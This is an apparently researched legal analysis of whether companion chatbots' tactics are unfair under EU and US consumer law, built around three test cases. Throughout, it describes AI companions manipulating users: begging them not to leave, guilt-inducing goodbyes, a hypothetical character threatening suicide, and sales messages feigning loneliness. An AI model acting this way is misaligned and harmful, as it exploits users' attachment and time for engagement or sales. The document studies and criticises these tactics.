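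An authority that relies only on the general clause may be unable to fine a company for a first offence. According to the guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union, member states may, for constitutional reasons, limit fines in coordinated cross-border actions to misleading, aggressive and blacklisted practices, and to traders who continue a practice after an authority has found it unfair. In those states, the company might only have to stop the practice.

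### The three test cases

The table applies each step to the three cases.

| Step | The goodbye: begs her to stay | The declaration: says it loves and misses him | The notification: lonely, offers a paid photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial practice | Yes, unless the goodbye was part of a story | Doubtful: close to being the product itself | Yes: it promotes a sale |
| Transactional decision | Staying, if the court follows the guidance | Renewing, but the link is remote | Buying the photo |
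| Blacklist | No | No | Item 26, only if such messages are persistent and unwanted |
| Misleading | Weak: she doesn't believe the claim | Weak: he doesn't take it literally | Strong if the message hides the price or its purpose |
| Aggressive | Possible if she is attached and the pleas persist | No pressure | Possible if it plays on her attachment |
| Professional diligence | Arguable breach | No clear breach | Probable breach |

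A single plea to one user who says goodbye is probably lawful. A company whose chatbot routinely answers goodbyes this way faces more legal risk, because its course of conduct is also a commercial practice and a court can consider the effect on everyone it reaches. If the app earns money from adverts, an authority has a reasonable case under the general clause, with perhaps slightly better than even odds. A finding of aggression would need more, such as repeated pleas or a long relationship that the company exploits. If the app charges a flat fee and sells nothing else, the case probably fails on the transactional decision requirement.

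The company's best argument is that it did not distort the user's economic behaviour. She had already decided to go to bed, could close the app at any moment, and lost half a minute and no money. If that counts as distortion, so does a shop assistant's "leaving already?" The authority can reply that a customer has no reason to feel responsible for the shop assistant, and that the Court of Justice condemned a similar appeal to sympathy in *Orange Polska*. That reply is fair, but it doesn't address the fact that the user lost no money.

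The chatbot's declaration of love is not an unfair practice. The subscriber asked for an affectionate companion, the message does not prompt him to make a decision, and the average consumer does not take a program's "I love you" as a statement of fact. The company would be more likely to breach Article 6 if it advertised the character as really having feelings, because that article covers claims about a product's nature and main characteristics.

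In response, an authority could consider months of declarations of affection together. MiniMax treats emotional bonds as a cause of retention, so on some apps the affection may be partly meant to secure the next payment. But pleasant service also makes customers stay, and recital 6 protects incentives that influence people without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The authority's argument would be much stronger if the declarations clustered around the renewal date or began when the user opened the cancellation page.

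**The notification** is probably unfair. It is an advert in the form of a personal message, and buying a photo is a transactional decision even without relying on the guidance. If the user learns the price only after she taps, the company has omitted material information before a decision that *Trento Sviluppo* already covers, since opening the offer is like entering a shop. The claim of loneliness also gives her a reason to buy that has nothing to do with the photo. Whether this is also undue influence depends mostly on how attached she is to the chatbot.

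The company would argue that she knows what the app sells, allowed notifications and has probably bought photos before. It would also argue that a flirtatious message with a price on it is an ordinary sales prompt in a product built around a character. If the message does show the price clearly, this defence is strong, and the authority would have to base its case on pressure or on the number of messages. The company could remove most of the uncertainty with a notification that reads "New photos available, €2".

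### The United Kingdom

British law started from the same Directive and now has its own version in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Section 228 covers aggressive practices and section 229 covers professional diligence, and both require that the practice be likely to change a transactional decision by the average consumer. Business Companion, a guide to trading standards law, explains that such decisions include any concerning the "purchase or supply" of a product and continue for the product's lifetime. That wording suits a chat in progress somewhat better than the EU's, because a user who stays is at least deciding whether the supply should continue. Business Companion's *Part 1. Types of vulnerability* also names loneliness and social isolation as possible causes of vulnerability, which the Directive does not. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Unfair commercial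 practices guidance* takes a similarly wide view of what counts as a commercial practice, and the authority can itself decide that a company has broken these rules, subject to appeal. A case about the goodbye would still be contestable in Britain, but the dispute would be more about whether a few words of pleading would change what a sensible adult does than about whether staying counts as a decision.

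## What do other EU rules and the 2026 proposals add?

Under the Directive, the case against a chatbot that begs its user to stay is weakest on whether staying in a chat is a transactional decision and whether a half-minute delay is long enough to matter. Negreiro and Anaç name three other EU laws that may apply to AI companions: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. Data protection law mostly concerns what a company does with what users confide, so the AI Act and the Digital Services Act apply more directly to how a chatbot persuades them.

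### Rules already in force

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

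In its February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, the Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly enough for the ban to cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The ban could therefore apply even if a company never told its chatbot to plead. Many manipulative farewells may well have come from such learning.

The requirement to show significant harm is the bigger obstacle. The guidelines include psychological harm, and the Act's recitals mention harm that builds up over time, so an authority need not consider each goodbye separately. It would still have to show that the chatbot's pleading is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and no experiment has tested that. A few extra seconds in a chat are not significant harm. A companion that threatens suicide when an attached and unwell user tries to leave is a much more plausible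 case.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, subject to the same harm threshold as Article 5(1)(a). Under the guidelines, loneliness does not count as such a vulnerability because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it might breach Article 5(1)(a). The paper on companion chatbots published by BEUC proposes that EU law cover manipulation without requiring physical harm. The AI Act's threshold already covers more than physical harm, but the criticism has some force because a small harm to each of a million users still falls outside the ban.

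Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This disclosure rule helps someone who mistakes a character for a human being, but not the users in the three test cases, who already know they are talking to an AI.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". It requires neither a transactional decision nor significant harm. But it covers only online platforms, which are, roughly, services that store their users' content and spread it to the public. Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to use, may qualify, while Replika, which gives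 each user a private companion, probably doesn't.

Article 25 also excludes practices that the Directive covers. If that means everything within the Directive's scope, Article 25 applies to almost nothing between traders and consumers. On a narrower reading, it excludes a practice only where the Directive's tests can decide whether that practice is unfair. Article 25 could then apply to a flat-fee app with public characters, where goodbyes may involve no transactional decision.

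### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November 2026. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the Act's title a misnomer because the proposal would replace the whole Directive and govern shops and doorstep sales as well as apps. The table compares the proposal with current law. Most of the details come from EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

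| Point | The Directive | The proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Each member state writes it into national law | A regulation, which applies directly |
| Continuing to use a service | A transactional decision only in the Commission's non-binding guidance | A transactional decision in the law itself (Article 3(3)) |
| Vulnerable consumers | Infirmity, age or credulity | Disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgment (Article 5(3)) |
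| Manipulative interfaces | No specific rule | A ban for every trader with an online interface (Article 10) |
| Blacklist | Only the legislature can change it | Ten digital designs join it, and the Commission can add more |
| Addictive features | No specific rule | Users must be able to switch them off (Article 17) |
| Fines by the Commission | None | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover, for infringements across much of the EU |

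For companion chatbots, Article 3(3) may matter most, because it would settle whether staying in a chat is a transactional decision. A company that charges a flat fee could no longer argue that a user who stayed to comfort her companion had made no economic choice. The authority would still have to prove that the companion's plea was unfair and that it was likely to change what the average consumer does. The experiment with Jessie would help prove the second point.

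The drawback of Article 3(3) is its breadth. A good joke or a cliffhanger also makes people keep using a service, so entertaining them would now count as affecting a transactional decision. Courts would need another test, such as professional diligence, to separate pressure from entertainment.

The new vulnerability test is harder to assess. Sibony and colleagues welcome it because it recognises that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. The circumstance has to be grave enough to impair judgment, so a recently widowed man who talks to a companion every night would have a good claim to protection, while someone who is merely rather lonely might not. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, is less satisfied with the test. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she argues that exhaustion,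 distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies watch for such weaknesses and adapt.

Much of Article 10's wording comes from the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 is not limited to platforms, so it would apply to Replika. It would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A company could argue that an interface consists of screens and buttons, and that a character's lines are content. The word "operate" weakens this argument, because a companion app operates mainly by producing those lines.

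Courts would then have to decide what "manipulate" means, which they have not had to do so far under the Directive. If they adopted Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, an open plea might fall outside the ban, but it would be a clear example of manipulation under Noggle's account.

An authority would not need to prove any effect for a blacklisted design. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten designs in the leaked draft, and most of them concern shopping, such as options that add extra products by default. Three come closer to companion chatbots:

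- Presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice. This is confirm-shaming. A guilt-inducing goodbye works in much the same way, but a user who is going to bed has not refused an offer.
- Constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made. A chatbot that pleads again after the second and third goodbye arguably does this. One that pleads once does not.
- Showing misleading notifications that suggest someone has contacted the user. A message in which a character says it is lonely is a doubtful fit, since the user knows what sent it. An alert about a waiting message that does not exist would fit much better.

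Domínguez de Olazábal confirms that fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse people's decisions are on the published list. The Commission could later add the practice of pleading with departing users to that list through a delegated act, without a new law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over whether extending outright bans in this way touches an essential element of the law, which the EU treaties reserve for the legislature.

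Some of the proposal's rules on money would also affect companion apps. Traders would have to show the real-money price of any item priced in a paid virtual currency. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a free trial could not become a paid plan unless the consumer actively accepted, and consumers could cancel a subscription online in a few clicks. A Nomi or Replika subscriber could then cancel without first discussing it with the character.

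The rules on advertising are narrower than some critics wanted. Goutbeek had urged the Commission to use the law against the incentives that advertising creates for AI companies. Article 12 would ban adverts that rely on profiles built from especially sensitive data, such as data about health. A companion app that learned of a user's insomnia from her chats could therefore breach the ban by using that information to target her with adverts for herbal tea. Loneliness in itself probably would not count as especially sensitive data. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out.

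### An off switch for adults

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. The relevant provision of the Digital Fairness Act is Article 17. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) summarises press reports that the draft included a right to switch off AI features that simulate a personal relationship to keep users interacting. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the published Article 17 covers "certain AI interactions", alongside autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. For the most part, it requires companies to provide an off switch for these features, and it does not ban them.

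Stanciuc describes the test as whether a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would, so an authority would not need a document showing intent. Any breach would also be unfair in itself under Article 5(4)(c). Once the authority had shown that a feature needed a switch, the lack of one would therefore prove the case.

A switch suits autoplay because autoplay is a separate function. Clinginess is a tendency in a model's writing, so a company can't simply turn it off. The company could still instruct the model to accept goodbyes, or have a second program check its replies to them. Flourish's 200 uneventful farewells suggest that this is feasible. It is less clear how much the switch should turn off. Removing all simulated affection would leave users with something that is hardly a companion if they didn't want one that pleads with them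 to stay, so a useful switch would remove only the pressure.

Companies might also make the switch hard to find, as Linky did with its notification settings. Article 29 would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. It would presumably also cover a companion that begged its user not to turn off such pleas.

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that the features stay on until the user turns them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and users' experience. She expects companies to make the controls tiresome and then blame the law, as happened with cookie banners. She also points out that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design wanted such features off until users chose them. That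 figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of public opinion.

Her complaint is especially strong for companion chatbots. Users who feel responsible for their companion may think using the switch would hurt it, and the more attached they are, the less likely they are to use the switch.

In its companion paper, BEUC had asked for an outright ban on features that companies design to be addictive. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes critics who thought the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros". Michael McGrath, the consumer protection commissioner, said the aim was to give consumers more choice and control. That is a reasonable approach to chatbots' affection in general, which many users want and some pay for, but a poor one to their pleading when users try to leave, because turning the pleading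 off by default would take very little from anyone and those who like it could turn it on.

Industry-friendly critics object to the whole category. In a statement from ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He adds that books and television might also fail a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

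Grady's point about evidence carries some weight here, because nobody has shown that manipulative farewells make anyone's use compulsive. An authority might therefore have a stronger case under Article 10, which does not mention compulsion. But consumer law does not require a medical diagnosis to restrain high-pressure selling, and an off switch is a mild remedy that needs less evidence than a ban.

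A company that provides an off switch may claim that it has done all the law requires. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to rule out this defence, so that the switch never becomes "a convenient defense for manipulation". A court would probably reject the defence even under the current proposal, because Article 5(4)(c) makes a breach of Article 17 unfair, but it does not follow that complying with Article 17 makes a practice fair.

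### The value of lost time

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. According to Eastmoney, the measures would prevent €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035, or €8 billion to €9 billion a year. Lost time would then make up over a third of the €13.7 billion. Eastmoney puts the recurring cost to businesses at €678 million a year.

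These figures cover the whole proposal, and companion chatbots can account for only a small part of them. On the earlier estimate, manipulative farewells take 6 to 45 minutes a year from a daily user. If an hour is worth €10, each user loses €1 to €7.50 a year, and ten million such users would lose €10 million to €75 million, well under 1% of the total. The Commission's estimate is more useful as a precedent, because a company will find it harder to argue that a lost evening harms no economic interest once the Commission has given time a monetary value.

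### Stricter rules for children

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would go further for minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would require providers of AI companions that minors can access to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to general conversational chatbots. Companies would therefore have to prevent this behaviour with minors, whereas adults would have to find the setting to switch it off.

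Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said at the launch that chatbots could no longer play the part of "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). The provision itself is narrower. Roeingh reads it as targeting the design choices that turn companionship into dependency, not companionship itself.

Providers would also have to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and keep monitoring them afterwards, though the smallest companies would be exempt from the monitoring. A social network or game could not activate a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires. Roeingh illustrates the need for that exception with a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next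 day to a chatbot that cannot use that conversation.

*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey that gives a reason for including general chatbots. YouGov questioned 970 French children aged 11 to 17 in June 2026. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, and 14% of the generative AI users in that age group said they confided in it. The proposal sets a minimum age for social media, but according to Galissaire it takes a notably different approach to chatbots.

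Roeingh's main criticism is that nobody can say in advance where attachment becomes dependency. His example is a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises to always be there. None of these messages seems harmful alone, but together they may teach her to rely on it. He places a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves in the grey area where regular use turns into reliance, so a regulator would naturally look for guilt-inducing goodbyes.

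Testing a chatbot for this would be difficult. A provider could run a trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues, but their participants were adults, and it would be hard to justify deliberately giving children a version that might make them dependent. Their finding about moderate warmth also suggests that removing exaggerated displays of devotion is not enough. A provider could more easily check for particular behaviours, such as pleading when users say goodbye, but passing that check would not show that its chatbot was safe.

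Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly mention training, where much of the behaviour begins. That seems a smaller problem, because a provider that has to avoid a behaviour must do so wherever it came from, and retraining the model may be the only way.

Eurochild, a children's rights network, welcomed both proposals, with some reservations about the Digital Fairness Act. The KIDS Act could also benefit adults indirectly. Its duty depends on whether minors can access the chatbot, so a company whose terms require users to be 18 may still have to comply. It would then have to check ages or give everyone the more restrained version.

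### What the proposals mean for cases now

Neither proposal is law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act by 12 November. There had been no further steps by early December. Eastmoney reports that the German government objected in October, before publication, that the case for replacing the Directive with a regulation was not sufficiently proven. The new rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Negotiations on EU laws of this size often take a year or two, so the Directive will probably govern companion chatbots until at least 2028.

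In the meantime, a company challenged by an authority could cite the proposal to argue that the Directive does not already treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Otherwise, the company could say, the legislature would not need to state it. Sibony and colleagues instead describe Article 3(3) as a clarification that consolidates existing interpretations of the Directive. The Commission's 2021 guidance supports them, but a judge who already doubted that guidance may see the new article as a sign that the doubt was reasonable.

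## Are the tactics unfair or deceptive under United States law?

A court applying Section 5 looks for a false impression or an injury, and American law has no equivalent of the transactional decision. The FTC can therefore challenge a chatbot's plea without arguing that a woman on her way to bed is making an economic choice, but it still has to explain what she lost.

The test for deception under Section 5 comes from a 1983 FTC policy statement to Congress, and Congress put the test for unfairness into the statute in 1994. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* extends Section 5's ban to foreign companies whose conduct is likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, which matters for apps such as Talkie. The ban also covers material conduct inside the United States that harms people elsewhere, so the FTC could in principle seek refunds for European users of an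 American app. The provision on foreign commerce lapses on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

### What would the user have to believe?

Under the FTC's (1983) test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material. Information is material if it is likely to affect consumers' choice of a product or their conduct regarding it. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled.

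Materiality is the easiest element of deception to establish, because continuing to use an app is conduct regarding a product. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material.

It is much harder to show that "I need you" misleads anyone, because an adult who has used Replika for a week does not think the software suffers while she sleeps. The FTC generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and a company is not liable for every odd misunderstanding. As an example, the 1983 statement quotes an earlier decision about the few people who might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

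Labelling the character as AI helps the company, but not in every case. The FTC judges the overall impression a message gives, and warns that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive one. If a character insisted for months that it was secretly conscious, a line of small print might not be enough. The FTC also judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, so an app that advertises to isolated people could not rely on how a less isolated, more sceptical person would read its messages.

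In the first test case, though, the user has no false belief that a label could correct. The plea may still work on her because of the ELIZA effect, but a law against deception is a poor fit because the message doesn't deceive anyone.

A better theory is that the company misleads the user about why she received that particular reply. She may assume that it follows from the character and the conversation, when the company's system chose it because people tended to answer similar lines. The FTC has treated hidden purposes as deceptive before, for instance when a salesman misrepresented why he was making contact. To win on this theory, the agency would probably need a survey of what users expect. Most would guess that the company behind a free app wants them to keep using it, but fewer would guess that a second model may score each possible reply by how likely they are to write back. If Replika's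 system worked that way, its slogan, "The AI companion who cares", would be useful evidence of what the company led users to expect.

### Would lost time, spending or dependence count as injury?

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Under the statute, it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Congress took this test from a letter in which the FTC (1980) explained to two senators how it would use its power.

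The letter weighs against a claim that a chatbot's sad goodbye is unfair. The FTC wrote that it is not concerned with trivial or speculative harm, that substantial injury usually means lost money, and that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". The statute does not mention emotional harm, so a court could take a broader view of injury. But the Senate committee that reported the 1994 amendment repeated the FTC's position, and a court would probably respect it.

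Lost time is the most direct result of a manipulative farewell. The loss is trivial for one user, since the plea that De Freitas and colleagues tested gained 26 seconds. Under a footnote in the 1980 letter, however, a small harm can be substantial if it affects many people. On the earlier estimate, an app with a million daily users might take 100,000 to 750,000 hours from them in a year. That sounds substantial, but small harms of this kind have usually been sums of money, and where courts have counted time, it was typically time that people spent recovering money they should never have lost. An argument based on lost minutes alone would be new, and the company would reply that people spend those minutes on an app they chose to install.

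Unwanted spending is the kind of injury the FTC knows best. Its letter gives the example of sellers who coerce people into buying things they don't want. The BIMOBIMO user who said she had to pay for more messages to win back an angry companion describes a loss that a court would recognise. The FTC would still have to separate unwanted purchases from ordinary ones, because a user who buys a photo and is glad of it hasn't been injured. Refund requests and purchases made within minutes of a companion's plea would help identify the unwanted ones.

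Dependence is the most serious of the three harms and the hardest to prove. Unwarranted health risks can make a practice unfair, and a significant risk of concrete harm is enough, so the FTC need not wait for someone to become ill. The difficulty is proving causation, since an expert witness for the company would point out that the trial by Kirk and colleagues found no measurable effect on average emotional or social health and did not test pleas to stay.

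The FTC wrote in its 1980 letter that emotional effects might possibly support a finding of unfairness in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, and it compared this to the law against debt collectors' harassing late-night telephone calls. A character that threatens suicide when an unwell user tries to leave could be such a case, particularly if she then loses sleep or needs treatment, but a character that says it will miss her is not.

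### Could she simply close the app?

The company's best defense against an unfairness claim is that users can close the app with one tap, because the FTC normally expects consumers to protect themselves by choosing something else.

But under the 1980 letter, a consumer may have a way to escape an injury and still be unable to reasonably avoid it. The FTC described its task as stopping sellers who create, or take advantage of, an obstacle to free decisions. One example is emotional high-pressure selling, in a case where teams of salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until she signed a contract. A chatbot cannot physically confine a user this way. Another example is undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as cancer patients who see advertisements for fake cures. The FTC limited that category to practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury, so a user's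 loneliness alone would not bring a chatbot's tactics within it.

Some users can avoid the harm much more easily than others. A user in her first week can switch to another app, but one who has talked to the same character for two years would have to give it up, and she may not have known when she started that it would plead with her to stay. In March 2026, the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said a panellist at a workshop on the data economy had made the related point that people may be reluctant to leave a service that "knows" them for one that doesn't (Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). The panellist was discussing personalisation in general, but the point applies especially strongly to a companion that remembers a user's divorce.

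Herrine proposes an "antidomination" approach to consumer law, under which courts would reinterpret the whole unfairness test, including injury, avoidability and the weighing of benefits. The approach starts from one party's power over another, which would suit companion chatbots well because the company controls something the user loves. But this is only a proposal for interpreting the law, and the FTC's current leadership is moving in the opposite direction.

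Weighing the benefits is the easiest step for the FTC, because only the benefits of the pleas count, not those of the companion as a whole, and Flourish does not use such pleas. The FTC also considers how a remedy would affect innovation, and the company would argue that training a model never to plead with users to stay makes it colder in general. The company could support that argument if its own tests showed this effect.

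### The three test cases

| Test case | Deception | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| The goodbye: begs her to stay | Weak: she doesn't believe that it needs her | Weak for a single plea; arguable if repeated pleas cost attached users sleep or money |
| The declaration: says it loves and misses him | Weak: he knows it is software | None: no injury |
| The notification: lonely, offers a paid photo | Strong if the message hides the price | Arguable: lost money counts, but she can decline |

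An authority would probably have a weaker case against goodbye tactics under American law than under EU law. The Directive's general clause requires an appreciable effect on an informed decision, while Section 5 requires an injury that a sensible person could not avoid, and losing half a minute is a small injury. The FTC would have a better case against a company whose records showed users staying up for hours after repeated pleas, especially if the company had measured this and kept using the pleas.

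The notification is different because money is at stake. Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A message that presents the photo as a gift could therefore be deceptive even if the price appears as soon as the user taps it. If the message shows the price, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness, and the company would answer that the user could easily avoid any injury by not buying the photo.

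As under the Directive, the declaration raises no real issue unless the company advertises the character as having real feelings.

### What the FTC has told companies

The FTC has reason to be careful with unfairness. In the 1970s it used this power against practices it thought violated public policy, and in 1978 it proposed limits on television adverts for sugary food during children's programmes. According to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), the Washington Post mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. The 1980 letter was part of the FTC's response. In the 1990s the agency almost stopped using unfairness, which became "the theory of last resort", in the words of a 2003 FTC account. It later returned to unfairness in cases of substantial injury.

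In September 2022, FTC staff again took a broad view of manipulative design in *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report on interfaces that trick people into buying things or giving up data. The report included confirm-shaming among these designs.

Two posts on the FTC's business blog then applied similar ideas to chatbots. In *The Luring Test* (2023), FTC staff lawyer Atleson warned that people trust chatbots more when they use personal pronouns and emojis, and may come to think that the software understands them and is on their side. He wrote that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it leads people to take "actions contrary to their intended goals", whether or not the company intended that effect. A user who wants to go to bed but stays to comfort a character fits that description. But the phrase omits most of the unfairness test, including substantial injury, and a staff post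 does not bind the courts or the FTC.

The second post, Atleson's *Succor Borne Every Minute* (2024), addressed bots marketed for companionship, romance and therapy. The law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *The FTC Enters the Chat* (2024), quotes his reminder that "AI girlfriends are neither girls nor friends". Atleson told companies to label paid content in a chat and not to use people's relationships with bots for commercial manipulation. This is the closest the FTC's staff have come to addressing the third test case.

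Neither post should now be taken as FTC guidance. In March 2025, under new leadership, the agency deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most from the previous chair's tenure, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. *The Luring Test* was one of them. The 2024 post appeared on the same blog in the same period and was probably deleted too. New York University's law school reprinted both, so the texts are still available. Deleting a post doesn't change the statute, and a court may still find the reasoning persuasive, but a company would point out that the agency no longer stands behind it.

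The FTC's enforcement policy changed as well. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review investigations and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews in bulk. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a dual approach in which the agency still pursues companies that lie about what their AI can do but has largely stopped pursuing them for what the AI does. Under this approach, the FTC is likely to pursue a company for an advert that overstates a companion's therapeutic value, but not for the companion's pleading.

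Mufarrige explained the Rytr decision by saying that the original complaint did not allege facts that made injury likely and ignored AI's obvious benefits. He was speaking for himself, but he runs the bureau that would bring a case against a companion app. His reasoning does not rule out action against manipulative farewells, because a companion app sends the manipulative message itself, whereas Rytr's tool could have caused harm only if its users misused it. But on that reasoning, the staff would want measurements of harm before they began a case.

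The FTC is still interested in companion chatbots, but its study of them concerns children and teenagers. Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, pointed out that the agency's own resolution on investigating AI products names the elderly as well as children among vulnerable groups. They also described the isolation of many disabled people, which may make them more likely to seek company from a chatbot. Proskauer's *FTC Focus* (2026) concludes that the agency is redefining which legal theories it considers sustainable more than retreating from enforcement.

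One of the FTC's newer theories could reach engagement optimization. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The statement mainly targets state law, especially Colorado's AI act, but its reasoning extends beyond politics. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its model away from what consumers expect may deceive them unless it makes clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested". Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the draft mentions personal relationships among the areas in which people have learned to trust AI.

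A user who says good night is asking the chatbot to say goodbye. A company that has trained its model to prefer replies that keep her talking is pursuing a different objective, and hardly any company tells users so at that moment. The FTC clearly did not write the proposal with this in mind, and its default expectation is accuracy, which matters less in a conversation with a fictional character. Still, it would be difficult to explain why hidden political steering deceives people and hidden commercial steering does not.

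### How state consumer statutes can reach further

State attorneys general can act if the FTC does not. Many state consumer statutes copy the wording of Section 5, but state courts do not always apply the federal test. In some states, that difference could decide a case about how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye.

North Carolina courts, for example, have treated a practice as unfair if it is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. Those words come from a 1964 FTC list. In 1980 the FTC said that it would no longer treat unethical conduct as a separate ground for unfairness, because such conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. Under the older test, a court could find it oppressive to exploit a lonely user's guilt, and would not have to ask whether she could have closed the app.

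Sawchak and Nelson (2012), lawyers who represent businesses, argue in *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices* that North Carolina's courts should add the federal requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. This has some merit, since words like "unscrupulous" give a company little warning of what it may not do. But it would make the state test much less useful for companion chatbots.

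Some state laws are narrower than Section 5 because they list particular deceptive acts and have no general ban on unfairness. Consumers who sue under these statutes often have to show that they lost money or property. A subscriber may be able to claim part of her fee, but a user of a free app who lost an hour's sleep usually has nothing to claim, so her state's attorney general would have to bring the case.

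Attorneys general are already using these statutes against AI companies. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) summarises a law firm's analysis that identifies AI posing as a licensed professional as one of their clearest priorities, as in Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI. These deception cases rest on a falsehood that can be checked, which makes a chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence much easier to challenge than a claim to be sad.

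### Is a chatbot's plea protected speech?

Any American authority that takes action against a company over its chatbot's words will face a defence under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech. The company will argue first that the chatbot's output is speech, and then that the law may not restrict speech of this kind.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on the first stage. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI character, killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that holding it liable would violate its users' right to receive speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had compared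 the output to video games and other protected media without adequately explaining why words strung together by a language model are expression. She let most of the claims proceed, including one under Florida's consumer statute.

The judge left open for later in the case whether chatbots have free speech rights, although news reports sometimes described the decision as a ruling that they have none. The parties then settled, and one trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

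The argument for First Amendment protection is stronger than the ruling may suggest. Keith Fentonmiller, arguing in Techdirt against the FTC's July proposal, relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave video games full protection even though they are interactive software sold for profit. He also cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive. People read a chatbot's replies as language, and a state that banned chatbots from criticising the governor would surely be restricting speech.

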